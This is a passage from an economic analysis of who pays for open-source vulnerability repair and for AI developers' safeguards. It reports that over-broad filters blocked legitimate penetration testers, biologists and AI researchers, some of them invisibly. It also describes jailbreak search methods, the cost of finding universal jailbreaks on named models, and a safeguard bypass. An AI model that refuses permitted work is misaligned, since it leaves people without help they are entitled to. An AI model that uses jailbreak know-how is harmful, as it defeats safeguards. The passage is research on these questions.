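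Garrity also complained that the work of checking reports was moving to the maintainers. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to them without review by an outside firm, in some cases at their request. In October Anthropic had put the number of unverified reports at nearly 5,000. It later found that many of its reports were duplicates and stopped counting them, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026), but maintainers had already received the duplicates.

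Anthropic does not dispute that repairs are lagging. When it launched a wider security programme in October, it wrote that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough (Anthropic, 2026). *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026), published the same day, explained that the company still had too few people to check what its models found. Only projects that ask get the free scans that curl tried, so maintainers can at least decide when to add to the queue.

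### Paying for people

In March 2026, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5m in grants, which Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage, according to the Linux Foundation. The money came from five corporate groups, since Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns DeepMind, and it may overlap with Anthropic's $2.5m donation in April. Most of these companies sell the AI models that people use to find flaws, so they are paying part of the cost that their products impose on maintainers, but they alone decide how much.

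Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, warned in the same announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem. Overworked maintainers also needed help sorting and processing the reports, which he thought OpenSSF could provide.

Alpha-Omega provides such help through grants that pay for security engineers to work inside open-source communities. Bodies such as the Rust Foundation hire the engineers. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* lists 26 of them in 11 communities, including those around Linux, PHP and Ruby. They started in May 2026 on six-month terms, which Alpha-Omega has since extended by six months.

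The engineers check reports before a maintainer has to read them, help write repairs and handle emergencies. Alpha-Omega projects that they will check or fix about 7,300 findings in six months, or around 11 per engineer each week. This is a rough estimate, extrapolated from two-week surveys of the engineers. Drupal, a system for building websites, has a firmer count. Through the combined work of its funded team and volunteers, it published 256 security advisories between June and October, more than in the previous 30 months combined.

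Much of an engineer's value comes from work other than programming. Ulises Gascón, whose Node.js post the grant funds, writes in Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* that the code change to fix a vulnerability is usually small, and that first-time maintainers get stuck on whether a report is valid and what to do next. Lodash, a popular JavaScript library, rejects about 95% of the reports it receives, including many with a working demonstration. GitHub provides a private copy of the code for preparing a repair, but the project's automatic tests don't run there, so the maintainer has to test by hand.

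These skills take time to learn, so a short contract may end soon after an engineer has learned them. If each engineer costs $200,000 a year (another invented figure), 26 of them cost $5.2m a year, and the whole $12.5m would keep them for less than two and a half years. The foundation for the programming languages Erlang and Elixir already says its work needs lasting funding. Its monthly count of new vulnerabilities rose from one in January to 80 in August.

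### Akrites and its engineers

Like curl, Linux has trouble with duplicate reports. In May its founder, Linus Torvalds, said they had made the project's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable."

The Linux Foundation launched Akrites in June to put one team between the companies that find flaws and the maintainers who fix them. The team is supposed to merge duplicate reports, help write the repair and arrange when to publish it. The Linux Foundation (2026) says Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that have no active maintainer. The founders include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and also banks, telephone companies and security vendors.

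Alpha-Omega provided money to start Akrites, but members are meant to sustain it. *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026) reports that each member has to lend between one and ten engineers and pay a fee that depends on its tier. With about 20 founding members, this should yield between 20 and 200 engineers. Akrites gets skilled people it might struggle to hire, but their employers can recall them when company products need attention.

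A company that doesn't join will still receive the repairs, so Akrites has to offer members something extra. Higher membership tiers bring more benefits, much as TippingPoint's customers got protection before the public got a fix. Early knowledge of flaws would be especially valuable but dangerous. Akrites' founders acknowledge in *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together* that each additional party that knows about an unrepaired flaw makes a leak more likely.

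They also promise to judge their success by how many systems have installed a repair rather than how many repairs they publish. This standard is demanding because AI speeds up the attacks on late installers that worried Rescorla. To meet it, they will need cooperation from hospitals, power companies and others who may have no spare staff either.

By August, Akrites had received thousands of reports. Robinson, its chief technology officer, estimated that 30% of them were duplicates. Akrites planned to start taking automated reports in September.

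### Repairs for paying customers

Vendors can't easily charge for a repair once it is public, but they can charge for adapting it to the versions their customers run. Suppose a bank uses version 2 of a library and the maintainer fixes a flaw only in version 5. Upgrading might break the bank's own software, so a vendor can rewrite the repair for version 2 and sell it by subscription, as Red Hat has done for years with Linux.

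Project Lightwell, which IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched in May 2026, seems to extend this business. A Red Hat engineer told Poireault that it would serve the company's business customers where the package versions they use are at risk. The project is backed by $5bn, 400 times the $12.5m in grants. Unlike the grants, it is a commercial investment that IBM presumably expects to earn back.

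Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, started Athena in June with the banks JPMorgan Chase and BNY. Chainguard's security chief, Quincy Castro, said banks had used advanced AI models to find flaws that they were "not equipped to fix". These banks have a strong private reason to pay for repairs and the money to do so.

Paying customers can support far more repair work than donors have so far. Other users also benefit if a vendor sends its repairs back to the original project. If the vendor gives them only to subscribers, the maintainer gets no help, and attackers who obtain a repaired copy can use it to work out how to attack everyone else. Chainguard and Red Hat are members of Akrites, which promises to return repairs to the original projects.

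The table separates credits, cash and commercial investment because a dollar of each buys different things.

| Effort | Who pays | What they provide | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Up to $100m in credits; $4m in cash | Credits for a trial period, then list prices |
| Anthropic's August fund | Anthropic | $35m in credits | Pilot grants first |
| Linux Foundation grants | Five AI and cloud groups | $12.5m in cash | One announced sum |
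| Alpha-Omega's engineers | Alpha-Omega's donors | 26 engineers | Six months, renewed once |
| Akrites | Its members, with start-up money from Alpha-Omega | One to ten engineers per member; fees | While members stay |
| Athena | Chainguard, with two banks | Commercial repair work | While it serves its backers |
| Project Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | $5bn in commercial investment | While customers make it worthwhile |

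Some announcements give a single total for different kinds of support. For example, GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* promises $5.5m in "Azure credits and funding", so a maintainer can't tell how much could pay a salary.

### Ninety-nine checked reports

In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft put more resources into each report before sending it. They reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026).

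商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) describes how a Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out a specific repair before the maintainer heard about it. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-editing program, said that just reading and understanding a report had previously taken 30 minutes to an hour.

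By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws (56%), compared with 12% for Anthropic's reports. The comparison favours the pilot because all six of its projects had already received support from GitHub's security fund, while Anthropic had sent reports to 680 projects, some of which may have had nobody available to respond. Only 14 of the 55 fixes had reached an official release, so most users were still waiting for the other 41.

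Microsoft used the same tool on Linux, where developers accepted 38 fixes after 59 reports (Zhang, 2026, *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*). Many developers are paid to work on Linux, so this result may not carry over to a project that two volunteers run in their spare time.

The researchers spent about two days on manual checks for each project. That is about an hour per report if it means two days of one person's time, or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers worked both days. At $100 an hour, checking all 5,087 of Anthropic's reports the same way would cost between $0.5m and $3.5m. That is small compared with $100m in credits, but it leaves out the maintainers' time and assumes that Anthropic could find enough skilled people.

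### The CVE contract

Defenders also need a shared record of which flaws exist. CVE numbers, such as CVE-2014-0160 for Heartbleed, let a software maker, a government agency and a hospital's scanning program identify a flaw by the same label. The US government pays MITRE, a non-profit, to operate the CVE system, which the rest of the world uses for free.

On 15 April 2025, cybersecurity staff around the world learned from a MITRE vice-president's letter that funding for the CVE program would run out the next day. MITRE said that without a contract it would add no new entries and the website would eventually close. That evening CISA extended the $57.8m contract by 11 months, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months*.

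Members of the CVE board announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, which they had been planning for a year, to end CVE's dependence on one government. The European Union's cybersecurity agency developed its own numbering system, and VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case MITRE stopped issuing them. These backups are useful, but defenders would lose much of the benefit of a common record if several systems numbered the same flaws separately.

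In January 2026 the CVE board learned that there would be "no funding cliff in March". The CVE programme used to compete for whatever money CISA had left after paying for other programmes, but it now appears to have a protected line in the agency's budget, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). Pete Allor, a board member who helped found the CVE Foundation, called this "a huge change", and the foundation began to reconsider its plans.

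The new contract is secret, even from the board. One member asked at several meetings to see it, but MITRE refused, citing legal protections. The government has not answered a freedom-of-information request for it. So outsiders don't know how much CISA pays, how long the contract lasts or how anyone will judge MITRE's performance.

The amount matters more now because the work has grown quickly. By 29 October 2026 the system had published 88,601 entries that year, up 125% from about 39,300 at the same point in 2025, according to figures Gascón cites. If the budget was set for the old volume, MITRE has to process each entry with less than half as much money. Automation may make that possible, but only someone who has seen the contract could tell whether MITRE has enough money.

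The contract doesn't cover all of the work, either. Many organisations assign numbers for their own software, and often pay for it themselves. The organisation that Gascón helps to run for JavaScript projects went from three entries in 2025 to almost 150 by the autumn of 2026. So people whom MITRE does not pay are doing much of the extra work.

### Gold Eagle

A CVE number identifies a flaw but does not repair it. The White House launched Gold Eagle in July 2026 to speed up repairs as well. The programme is supposed to create a central clearinghouse that receives reports of flaws in open-source software and in the systems of American infrastructure companies, and coordinates the fixes. CISA, the Treasury, the Department of Defense and private companies are expected to take part, Poireault reports.

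The White House said Gold Eagle would use the government's "existing authorities and resources". Agencies could start without waiting for Congress to approve a budget, but they have to take staff for it from other work. A clearinghouse without enough staff would mostly add another queue, and CISA was already short of people. By March it had gone through budget cuts, staff reductions and leadership changes, and had lacked a Senate-confirmed director for more than a year, according to CSO Online.

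Maintainers also have reason to be wary of giving the government a list of unrepaired flaws, because the Department of Defense includes the National Security Agency (NSA), which has used such flaws for spying. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an NSA tool for attacking Windows, and criminals soon used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware. Many maintainers live outside the United States, and they may prefer to report to an organisation that would use their reports only to fix the flaws.

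Akrites could do much of the same work without this conflict, and has promised to coordinate with government programmes. Unlike Akrites, the government has a direct relationship with the agencies that oversee banks and power companies, which it could use to get repairs installed. But if finders send each flaw separately to Akrites, Gold Eagle and the maintainer, all three will have to remove duplicates.

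### How each kind of funding fails

A single sponsor avoids the free-riding problem because it doesn't have to persuade anyone else to pay. But if it leaves, the project loses its whole budget, as Shadowserver discovered. Suppose each sponsor has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. A project with one sponsor has a 10% chance of losing everything, while one with ten equal sponsors who decide independently has only about one chance in 7,000 of losing more than half its income. Real sponsors are less independent. The five groups behind the Linux Foundation's grants, for example, all depend on the AI business and might cut their donations in the same bad year.

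Money that follows a crisis arrives after the harm and goes to whichever project is in the news. It also tends to stop before the need does. In the earlier worked example, where a quarter of the defence went stale each year, the best stock was 19 units, which left the public with $5m of harm a year. If a burst of donations pays for that stock and nobody maintains it, only eight units are left after three years and the yearly harm rises to $11m. Multi-year pledges with staggered renewal dates would reduce this problem, as would paying for staff who stay after the publicity fades.

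Credits can make defenders dependent on the supplier. A project that builds its scanning and repair tools around one company's model has to pay list prices when the credits run out, or rebuild the tools for another model. Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview for Glasswing participants at $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. A scan that reads 20 million tokens and writes 2 million would cost $750, or $9,000 a year if run monthly. A bank could easily afford that, but OpenSSL's yearly donations before Heartbleed would have paid for fewer than three scans. The supplier can also change who gets access and on what terms. Donors could avoid much of this by giving cash, or credits that work with several suppliers.

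Developers can pay for their own safeguards with subscription revenue, but free filters and jailbreak test sets that many companies share are more like OpenSSL. If a thousand companies build chatbots around the same free filter, a new jailbreak may work against all of them. A few permanent engineers, paid by several sponsors on multi-year terms, would protect those companies better than a large gift after the first scandal.

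## What AI developers spend on their own safeguards, and why it varies

AI developers fund most of their safeguards from what customers pay to use their models. No large developer appears to publish its total spending on them. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed some of these costs, usually as percentages. Outsiders have measured how hard some developers' safeguards are to break.

### Running the filters

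Anthropic has published the most about the cost of filters. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes two filters, one for the user's request and one for the model's answer, which together added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model. At that rate, a developer that spends $1bn a year running its models (an invented figure) would pay another $237m a year for the filters.

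A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made filtering much cheaper. They first replaced the pair with a single filter that reads the request and answer together. It was harder to fool but cost about 50% more. They then added a cheaper filter that checks everything first and sends roughly the most suspicious tenth to the expensive one. With newer models and better software, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. Finally, they used a probe for the first check. This is a simple calculation on signals the main model already produces while answering, so it costs almost nothing. The finished system cost about a fortieth as much as the single filter.

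If the single filter would have added about 36% to the cost of running the model (1.5 times 23.7%), the finished system adds less than 1%, or about $9m a year for the $1bn developer. This estimate is rough because the filters protected different models.

Testing the new systems took over 1,700 hours of red teaming. At $100 an hour, that would cost about $170,000, far less than running even the cheaper filters. Anthropic has published the method, so competitors can get much of the saving without paying for the research, although they have to train and test filters for their own models.

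Developers also have to pay for refusal training with each new model. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It does not give the cost of the training that produced the improvement.

### Turning away honest customers

The newer filters also made fewer mistakes. The 2025 pair raised the share of conversations the model refused by 0.38 percentage points, while the 2026 system flagged 0.05% of traffic. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, refusals caused by the filters would fall from 380,000 a day to 50,000.

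Those filters dealt with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Fable 5's filters also covered cyberattacks and most questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic says they intervened in less than 5% of sessions, and that the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead. Far more customers noticed these safeguards than the earlier ones, though the 5% is not directly comparable with the 0.05%, because one session can contain many requests and a weaker answer is better than none.

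Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", meaning that the filters block some requests that Anthropic thinks are probably harmless. A wider margin catches more of the dangerous requests near the boundary. It also means someone who gets slightly past the filter may gain nothing dangerous. Fable 5's margin was much wider than that of any earlier Anthropic model.

Many of the people blocked by the margin are defenders. Anthropic says Fable 5's filters block penetration testing (breaking into a client's network with permission) and bug bounty work. They also block much low-risk work, such as looking for flaws that other models can already find. Security staff who need to do this work can use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, but only if Anthropic has approved their organisation.

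### Staff, account checks and investigations

In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams. It did not say how many people this involved. The company paid their salaries and gave up the work they would otherwise have done.

After the launch, Anthropic began to set up a team to watch for jailbreak reports day and night. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time employees, even before allowing for holidays.

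Account checks let a developer treat customers differently. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as high risk. Anthropic vets the organisations that apply for Mythos 5, which takes work and makes legitimate customers wait.

Monitoring also affects customers' privacy. Misuse may be apparent only across a series of requests, so Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It promises not to train models on this data and to log every time an employee looks at it. Law firms and hospitals may still prefer a supplier that doesn't keep their data.

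OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions the "significant compute cost" of monitoring all outside use of Astra in which the model operates tools. This monitoring looks for the model acting against its instructions rather than for misuse, but monitoring for misuse on the same scale would also mean reading a huge number of long sessions.

A developer that finds serious misuse of its models may publish a threat report. In 2025, for example, Anthropic described what it called the first reported cyber-espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Such a report helps competitors and potential victims, who pay nothing for it. The developer gets some credit for vigilance but also has to admit that its model was useful to spies. A developer that never looks for misuse has none to report, so a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety.

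The table sets out the parts of the bill.

| Cost | What developers have published | What they apparently have not |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Test results before and after | The cost of the training |
| Filters | 23.7% extra computing in 2025; a 40-fold saving on a later filter in 2026 | Yearly spending in dollars |
| False refusals | 0.38 percentage points, then 0.05%; under 5% of sessions for Fable 5 | Lost sales |
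| Safeguards staff | Anthropic doubled its cyber team | Numbers and salaries |
| Account checks | Who may apply for special access | The cost of each check |
| Monitoring and threat reports | "Significant" computing cost for one system at OpenAI | The amount, and the number of investigators |

### The price of breaking in

Without these figures, outsiders can't compare what developers spend, but they can test how well their safeguards work. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, ran the same tests on four leading models in July 2026. It defines a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

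*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) combined 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. A computer chose 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. The harmful requests came from five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

Trying every attack on all 360 requests and all four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so the researchers began with eight requests per domain and dropped any attack that failed on more than half. They tried the remaining attacks on another 24 requests, and ran only those that again worked at least half the time on the full set of 72.

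| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), about one in 16 random attacks on Grok 4.5 was a universal jailbreak. Each success cost $58, so each attempt cost a little under $4 before statistical corrections. For cyber requests alone, a universal jailbreak cost $24.

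The $14,000 is a lower bound. If three in 1,000 possible attacks worked on Fable 5, a search of 1,000 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. Finding none therefore suggests that successful attacks are rarer than that, and so expensive to find, but they may still exist.

The figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. Most people would have to spend time or money building something similar. On the other hand, the test left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which are often the most effective. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. Within days of the launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers consistently find ways around developers' safeguards.

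Timm and colleagues also checked only whether an answer was cooperative, relevant and specific, not whether it was correct. So $58 buys a model that complies, but its answers may not be enough to produce a working weapon. Their automatic grader probably undercounted successes. On 600 answers that human reviewers also graded, it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes.

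An attacker's cost per use also depends on how long the jailbreak lasts. If he spends $14,000 to find one and uses it 1,000 times before the developer notices, each use costs him $14. If the developer closes his account and repairs the safeguards after ten uses, each costs $1,400. A developer can therefore make misuse more expensive by improving its monitoring, even if its filters stay the same.

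### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by the time its experts need to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first system, using a publicly known weakness. Finding one on the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. At $100 an hour, the expert's time would have cost about $17 for the first system and over $700 for the second.

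By then the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It had seen much less progress on safeguards against non-biological misuse, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems.

The Decoder reported that in 2026 the institute's team needed about six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber requests on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. The six hours can't be compared directly with the seven hours, because the domain was different and the team may have had better tools.

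Anthropic's own tests suggest the same. Testers who found a universal jailbreak for its older pair of filters reported spending 27 hours on average. Only one person found one for the single filter that replaced the pair, and it took them 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the cheaper two-stage version, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. By the time Fable 5 came out, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours on a bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, though the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial.

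The institute concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends most on its developer's effort and resources. In data from a public competition, it found that general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. FAR.AI likewise points out that its two strongest performers had worked on layered defences for more than a year, and that the methods are public.

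Developers also direct effort to some dangers before others. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks found with the expert's attacks fell from ten to zero in biology, but stayed about the same or rose in the other four domains. Governments focus more on weapons than on fraud, although many more people are likely to encounter fraud.

### Where a refused attacker goes

An attacker who can use any of the four models FAR.AI tested needs to pay only $58, the cost of breaking Grok. That would not change if Anthropic spent enough to double the cost of breaking Fable 5 to $28,000. If Grok's developer matched Fable 5's safeguards instead, the attacker's lowest cost would rise to $278, the cost of breaking Gemini. It would reach $14,000 only if Google improved Gemini to that level too. As in Varian's weakest-link case, an extra dollar of defence does the most good at the developer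 with the weakest safeguards.

Displacement occurs when protecting one target sends the attacker to another. It is rarely complete, because targets are seldom equally rewarding. Suppose a fraud would bring in $50,000 with the best model and $20,000 with a poorly guarded one. If safeguards on the best model make the fraudster switch, he takes $30,000 less, and some fraudsters will decide that $20,000 isn't worth the risk.

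Economists have measured displacement in car theft. LoJack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car. If a thief takes the car, the company switches the transmitter on and the police follow the signal. Nothing on an American car showed that it had LoJack, so thieves could not avoid the cars that did. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, contrast this with visible measures such as deadbolt locks, which may simply send the burglar next door.

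Car theft fell by 50% in Boston and 35% in Newark after LoJack was introduced, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*. Ayres and Levitt estimated that buyers got less than 10% of the total benefit. Everyone else who parked in the city got the rest free, so too few people bought the device.

In Mexico the same device worked more like a visible lock. Ford installed it in certain models in four states and advertised this, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that their theft risk fell by 48%, or about 119 fewer thefts a year. But thefts of the same models in states without the programme rose by about 22 a year, offsetting 18% of the reduction. He found no clear rise in thefts of other models, probably because many thieves wanted parts for a particular car.

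How much AI misuse moves to other models should likewise depend on what the attacker needs. Almost any recent model can write a phishing email, so a fraudster loses little by switching. Someone who wants to break into a well-defended network may find only two or three models good enough, and switching between them won't help if they all have strong safeguards.

A user whose request is refused knows it at once and can try another model, much as a thief who sees a lock can try another car. Hidden monitoring could in principle deter misuse of all models, as hidden LoJack trackers deterred car theft in Boston. If misusers did not know which developers were watching and reporting them to the police, they would have to be careful with every model. The deterrent may be weaker than LoJack, though, because LoJack helped the police find thieves, while most misusers whom a developer catches probably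 lose only an account.

Hidden safeguards also upset honest users, who can't tell why the model is performing badly. Fable 5 came with safeguards that limited its help with developing leading AI models, without telling users when they applied. After AI researchers complained, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguards visible, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic warned that the filters would raise more false alarms while it refined them.

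### Models that anyone can download

An attacker refused by one AI model can switch to a downloadable, or open-weight, model at almost no cost. The UK AI Security Institute says that removing the safeguards from these models takes only basic techniques and little money.

These models are usually somewhat less capable. The security company F5 reports that the research group Epoch AI found the best of them were on average four months behind the best closed models in 2026. They can also be far cheaper. DeepSeek V4-Pro costs $0.87 per million tokens it writes, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.8, so an attacker who switches may save money.

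Safeguards on a closed model therefore mostly buy time. Suppose a new ability would let misusers do $300m of harm a year, and a downloadable model acquires it four months after the closed ones. Safeguards that hold on every closed model prevent about $100m of harm, and after that they prevent very little. The developers have to spend again on the next model, which has abilities that the downloadable ones still lack. (Epoch's four months is an average over many skills, and the gap may be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous one.)

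The AI Security Institute calls this period an "adaptation buffer" because defenders can use it to prepare. Project Glasswing was an attempt to do so, but if maintainers can't keep up with the reports, much of the time gained from the safeguards is wasted.

Open-weight developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This is their one safeguard that still works after the model is downloaded. The institute saw early evidence that this filtering can work but was unsure how precisely it can remove harmful knowledge while keeping useful knowledge. The cost is mainly one-off for each model, and the developer can't do more filtering after release.

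### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Developers have private reasons to spend on safeguards. A scandal hurts their reputation, and companies that put a model in front of their own customers want one that users can't easily get to produce embarrassing output. FAR.AI's leaderboard gives these buyers a number to compare, which Akerlof's used-car buyers lacked. FAR.AI also suggests that governments could require the leaderboard's minimum standard when they buy AI. But business customers still have little private reason to pay extra for safeguards that stop a model from helping someone build weapons.

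Fear of government action can be a stronger motive. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government banned foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write a demonstration of how to exploit one. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it shut both models down for everyone because it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality on the spot. The government lifted the order on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the resulting situation between the two sides a "fragile truce".

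To get Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic found that every other model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If this is right, honest programmers now face more false alarms, while attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, though government testers agreed that both its old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

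An example with invented numbers shows how such a threat can change a developer's decision. Suppose a stricter filter would prevent $100m of harm a year, of which the developer bears 4%, or $4m. The filter would also cause 50,000 subscribers to leave, each of whom pays $240 a year, so the developer would lose $12m in sales and therefore keeps the weaker filter. Now suppose the weaker filter also raises the chance of a government-ordered shutdown by five percentage points, and a shutdown would cost the developer $200m. That adds $10m to the expected cost of keeping the weaker filter, for a total of $14m, so the stricter filter is now cheaper.

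Competition discourages developers from adopting stricter filters. If a rival's model answers the questions that the stricter filter blocks, more subscribers will leave. If 100,000 left, the developer would lose $24m, so it would keep the weaker filter despite the threat of a shutdown. Delaying a release also reduces sales. Anthropic said it had made Fable 5's safeguards overly broad so that it could release the model sooner. That choice shifted some of the burden of a faster release onto biologists and security staff, whose legitimate questions the safeguards could block.

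A shutdown after any reported bypass would also give developers a reason to discourage people from looking for jailbreaks. Anthropic instead opened a new programme for reporting them and proposed a scale to help governments decide when to act. The scale rates a cyber jailbreak from 0 to 4 according to how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak scores 0 if it gives attackers nothing they couldn't get from another available model.

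This is a sensible way to judge a single jailbreak, because blocking help that is available elsewhere prevents little harm. But it also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else. Once a poorly guarded or downloadable model offers a dangerous ability, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in a well-guarded model counts as harmless, so the careful developer has less reason to pay to fix it.

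## Who pays the outside testers

Anthropic had a clear incentive to say that Fable 5's safeguards were strong, so findings from outsiders such as FAR.AI and the AI Security Institute are better evidence than its own claims. But outside testing takes skilled people and a lot of computing power, and the model's developer usually has the most money and the most immediate use for a test.

A tester that depends on the developer for its income has a reason to be lenient. Suppose a red-teaming firm earns $300,000 for testing a model before launch, and its client launches four models a year. If the firm reports a universal jailbreak and the launch slips, the client may hire someone else for the other three, and the firm would lose $900,000. Even if nobody offers a bribe, the firm will feel this pressure once it notices which of its competitors get hired again.

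The conflict matters more when the developer wants a report to show to customers or a government than when it just wants to find and repair weaknesses. A favourable report is useful to show them even if it is inaccurate, but a developer that wants to repair weaknesses wastes its money on a red team that misses them.

### Antivirus laboratories and their clients

People who couldn't judge antivirus software themselves could read published tests. Many of the early tests appeared in computer magazines, and they often contradicted one another. The founder of AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, was dissatisfied with these tests and began running his own. The laboratory has published regular results since 2004.

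A good test is expensive to run, but any buyer can read the published result for free, so laboratories have mostly charged the vendors. A vendor typically pays a fee to take part, and in return gets details of the malware it missed and the right to advertise a good result. A vendor that expects to do badly may stay out, so a laboratory that fails too many clients risks having fewer the next year.

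Vendors also complained about the tests, many of which only scanned a folder of known malware. A product that stopped programs when they behaved suspiciously could do badly on such a test while protecting real users well. BetaNews' *Security companies forge an anti-malware standards organization* (2008) quotes Righard Zwienenberg of the vendor Norman, who complained that most tests had a different winner and that testers seldom described their methods.

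In January 2008, more than 40 experts from security firms and testing bodies met in Bilbao to set up the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), according to Virus Bulletin's *New security software testing standards body formed* (2008). AMTSO set out to write guidelines for fair tests and to educate testers and users. VirusTotal later expected new scanners to follow AMTSO's testing practices.

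The vendors helped to write the rules for testing their own products. They knew the technology better than anyone, but they had an interest in rules that favoured their products. AMTSO describes itself as a "mutual benefit" non-profit, founded to improve business conditions in the trade. In *AMTSOlutely fabulous*, Harley (2010), who worked for the vendor ESET, conceded that after two years there was still confusion about what AMTSO did and stood for. A few months later another writer asked in a headline whether AMTSO was "just a great big con" (listed in the references of Surf Wiki's *Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization*).

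The disputes continued in February 2017, when Cylance and CrowdStrike, two of the newer vendors, publicly objected to testers' practices and AMTSO defended testers' right to check vendors' bold claims, according to Sophos' *Independent testing isn't perfect but it still helps make security products better* (2017). CrowdStrike tried and failed in court to stop one laboratory, NSS Labs, from publishing its results. NSS Labs later sued CrowdStrike, other vendors and AMTSO, alleging that they had conspired to boycott testers who would not follow AMTSO's standard. A judge dismissed the claims against AMTSO in 2019, and NSS Labs closed the following year in financial trouble. A laboratory that antagonises vendors can evidently face high legal costs.

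### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much pollution auditors' results depended on who paid them.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the regulator. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee. On paper there were safeguards, such as a limit of three consecutive years with the same factory and the regulator's power to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

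*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although taking and analysing all the samples typically cost about 40,000. Many auditors apparently didn't take them all.

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, a random half of them had a different system:

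- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

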